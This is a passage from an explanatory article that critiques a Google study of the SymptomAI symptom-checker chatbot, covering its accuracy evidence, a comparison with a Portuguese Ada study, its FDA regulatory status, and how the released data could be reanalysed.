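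Most of the improvement therefore came later, when other things could affect where people went. The app showed buttons for follow-up services, such as booking a remote consultation, only after people had stated their second plan. Some people may also have got better or worse, or taken the first available appointment. The study had no group without the symptom checker, so it can't separate these effects. For a company designing such an app, making the right appointment easy to book may matter as much as the list of conditions.

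The participants were also a small share of the app's users. CUF invited 33,746 people, 1,470 completed enrolment, and the researchers learned what 721 of them did. The physicians couldn't judge the 50 people who managed their symptoms at home, because there were no clinical notes. As in the SymptomAI study, the accuracy figures therefore leave out people who wrongly stayed at home.

The Portuguese study still had two features that SymptomAI's lacked. Ada's recommendations had eight defined levels, including "same day" and "2–3 days" for primary care, so physicians could mark them right or wrong. SymptomAI advised the person with the bladder infection to seek medical attention "as soon as possible", which could mean tonight or this week. Cotte and colleagues also recorded where people went for care. Google already surveyed participants at the end of the chat and again two weeks later, so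 it could easily have asked what care they planned to seek and, later, what they did.

### A prototype, and a separate product

Breda and colleagues make no commitment to a product, and they state that SymptomAI is "not for diagnostic use", isn't a medical device and hasn't undergone regulatory validation. The evidence supports this disclaimer better than it supports their claim that SymptomAI is superior to doctors.

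SymptomAI is also separate from the AI coach in the Google Health app. However, the coach's developers drew on feedback from thousands of people in research studies, including the symptom checker study, according to Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach*. Schaekermann and Chen present the symptom checker as an experiment to learn how people use personalised support when assessing symptoms at home.

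Google checks the coach with its own framework, which covers safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation and involves more than a million human annotations. The coach and SymptomAI have different instructions and purposes, so SymptomAI's 72.6% accuracy and the coach's safety checks each apply only to the system that was tested.

If Google wanted to sell SymptomAI in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could probably regulate it. Under federal law, a product intended for diagnosing disease, including software, is generally a medical device. A disclaimer alone doesn't exempt a product, because the FDA can also consider how the company promotes it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports diagnosis, but only if it advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so a chatbot that gives patients a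 list of possible diagnoses doesn't qualify.

The FDA has been more lenient with older symptom checkers. In 2022 guidance, it said it didn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to consult a provider. SymptomAI has a similar output, but it holds an open conversation rather than using a checklist, and the guidance wasn't written with language models in mind. The FDA can also change such guidance without a new law. A company would be unwise to assume that the policy covers a chatbot like this one, especially if it advertised the chatbot as more accurate than doctors.

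### What outsiders could check with the data

Breda and colleagues write that they are releasing the conversations and the doctors' evaluations to qualified researchers, with identifying details removed. They won't release the raw Fitbit data, because they couldn't fully anonymise some of it. They also promise to release their analysis code. The preprint's data statement gives no release date or instructions for applying. In the July announcement, they don't mention the dataset or name a journal for the paper.

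With the doctors' evaluations, outsiders could calculate the harm rate and see how severe the harms were and which agents caused them. They could also work out each doctor's accuracy and the base agent's exact score.

The study's conversations could be used for the triage test it lacked. Several new doctors could read each transcript without the agent's final message and decide how soon the person needed care. The researchers would then compare the doctors' answers with the agent's advice. Using five doctors per case, as the Verily study did, would also show how often doctors disagree. The researchers would have to record vague wording in the agent's advice as a separate problem.

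The most useful conversations would be those of the roughly 12,700 people who never reported a usable diagnosis, if the release includes them, because this group is the most likely to contain missed emergencies. Searching for warning signs such as chest pain, sudden weakness or thoughts of suicide would reduce the conversations to a manageable number, and doctors could check whether the agent told those people to get help immediately. The doctors still couldn't find out what happened to anyone afterwards.
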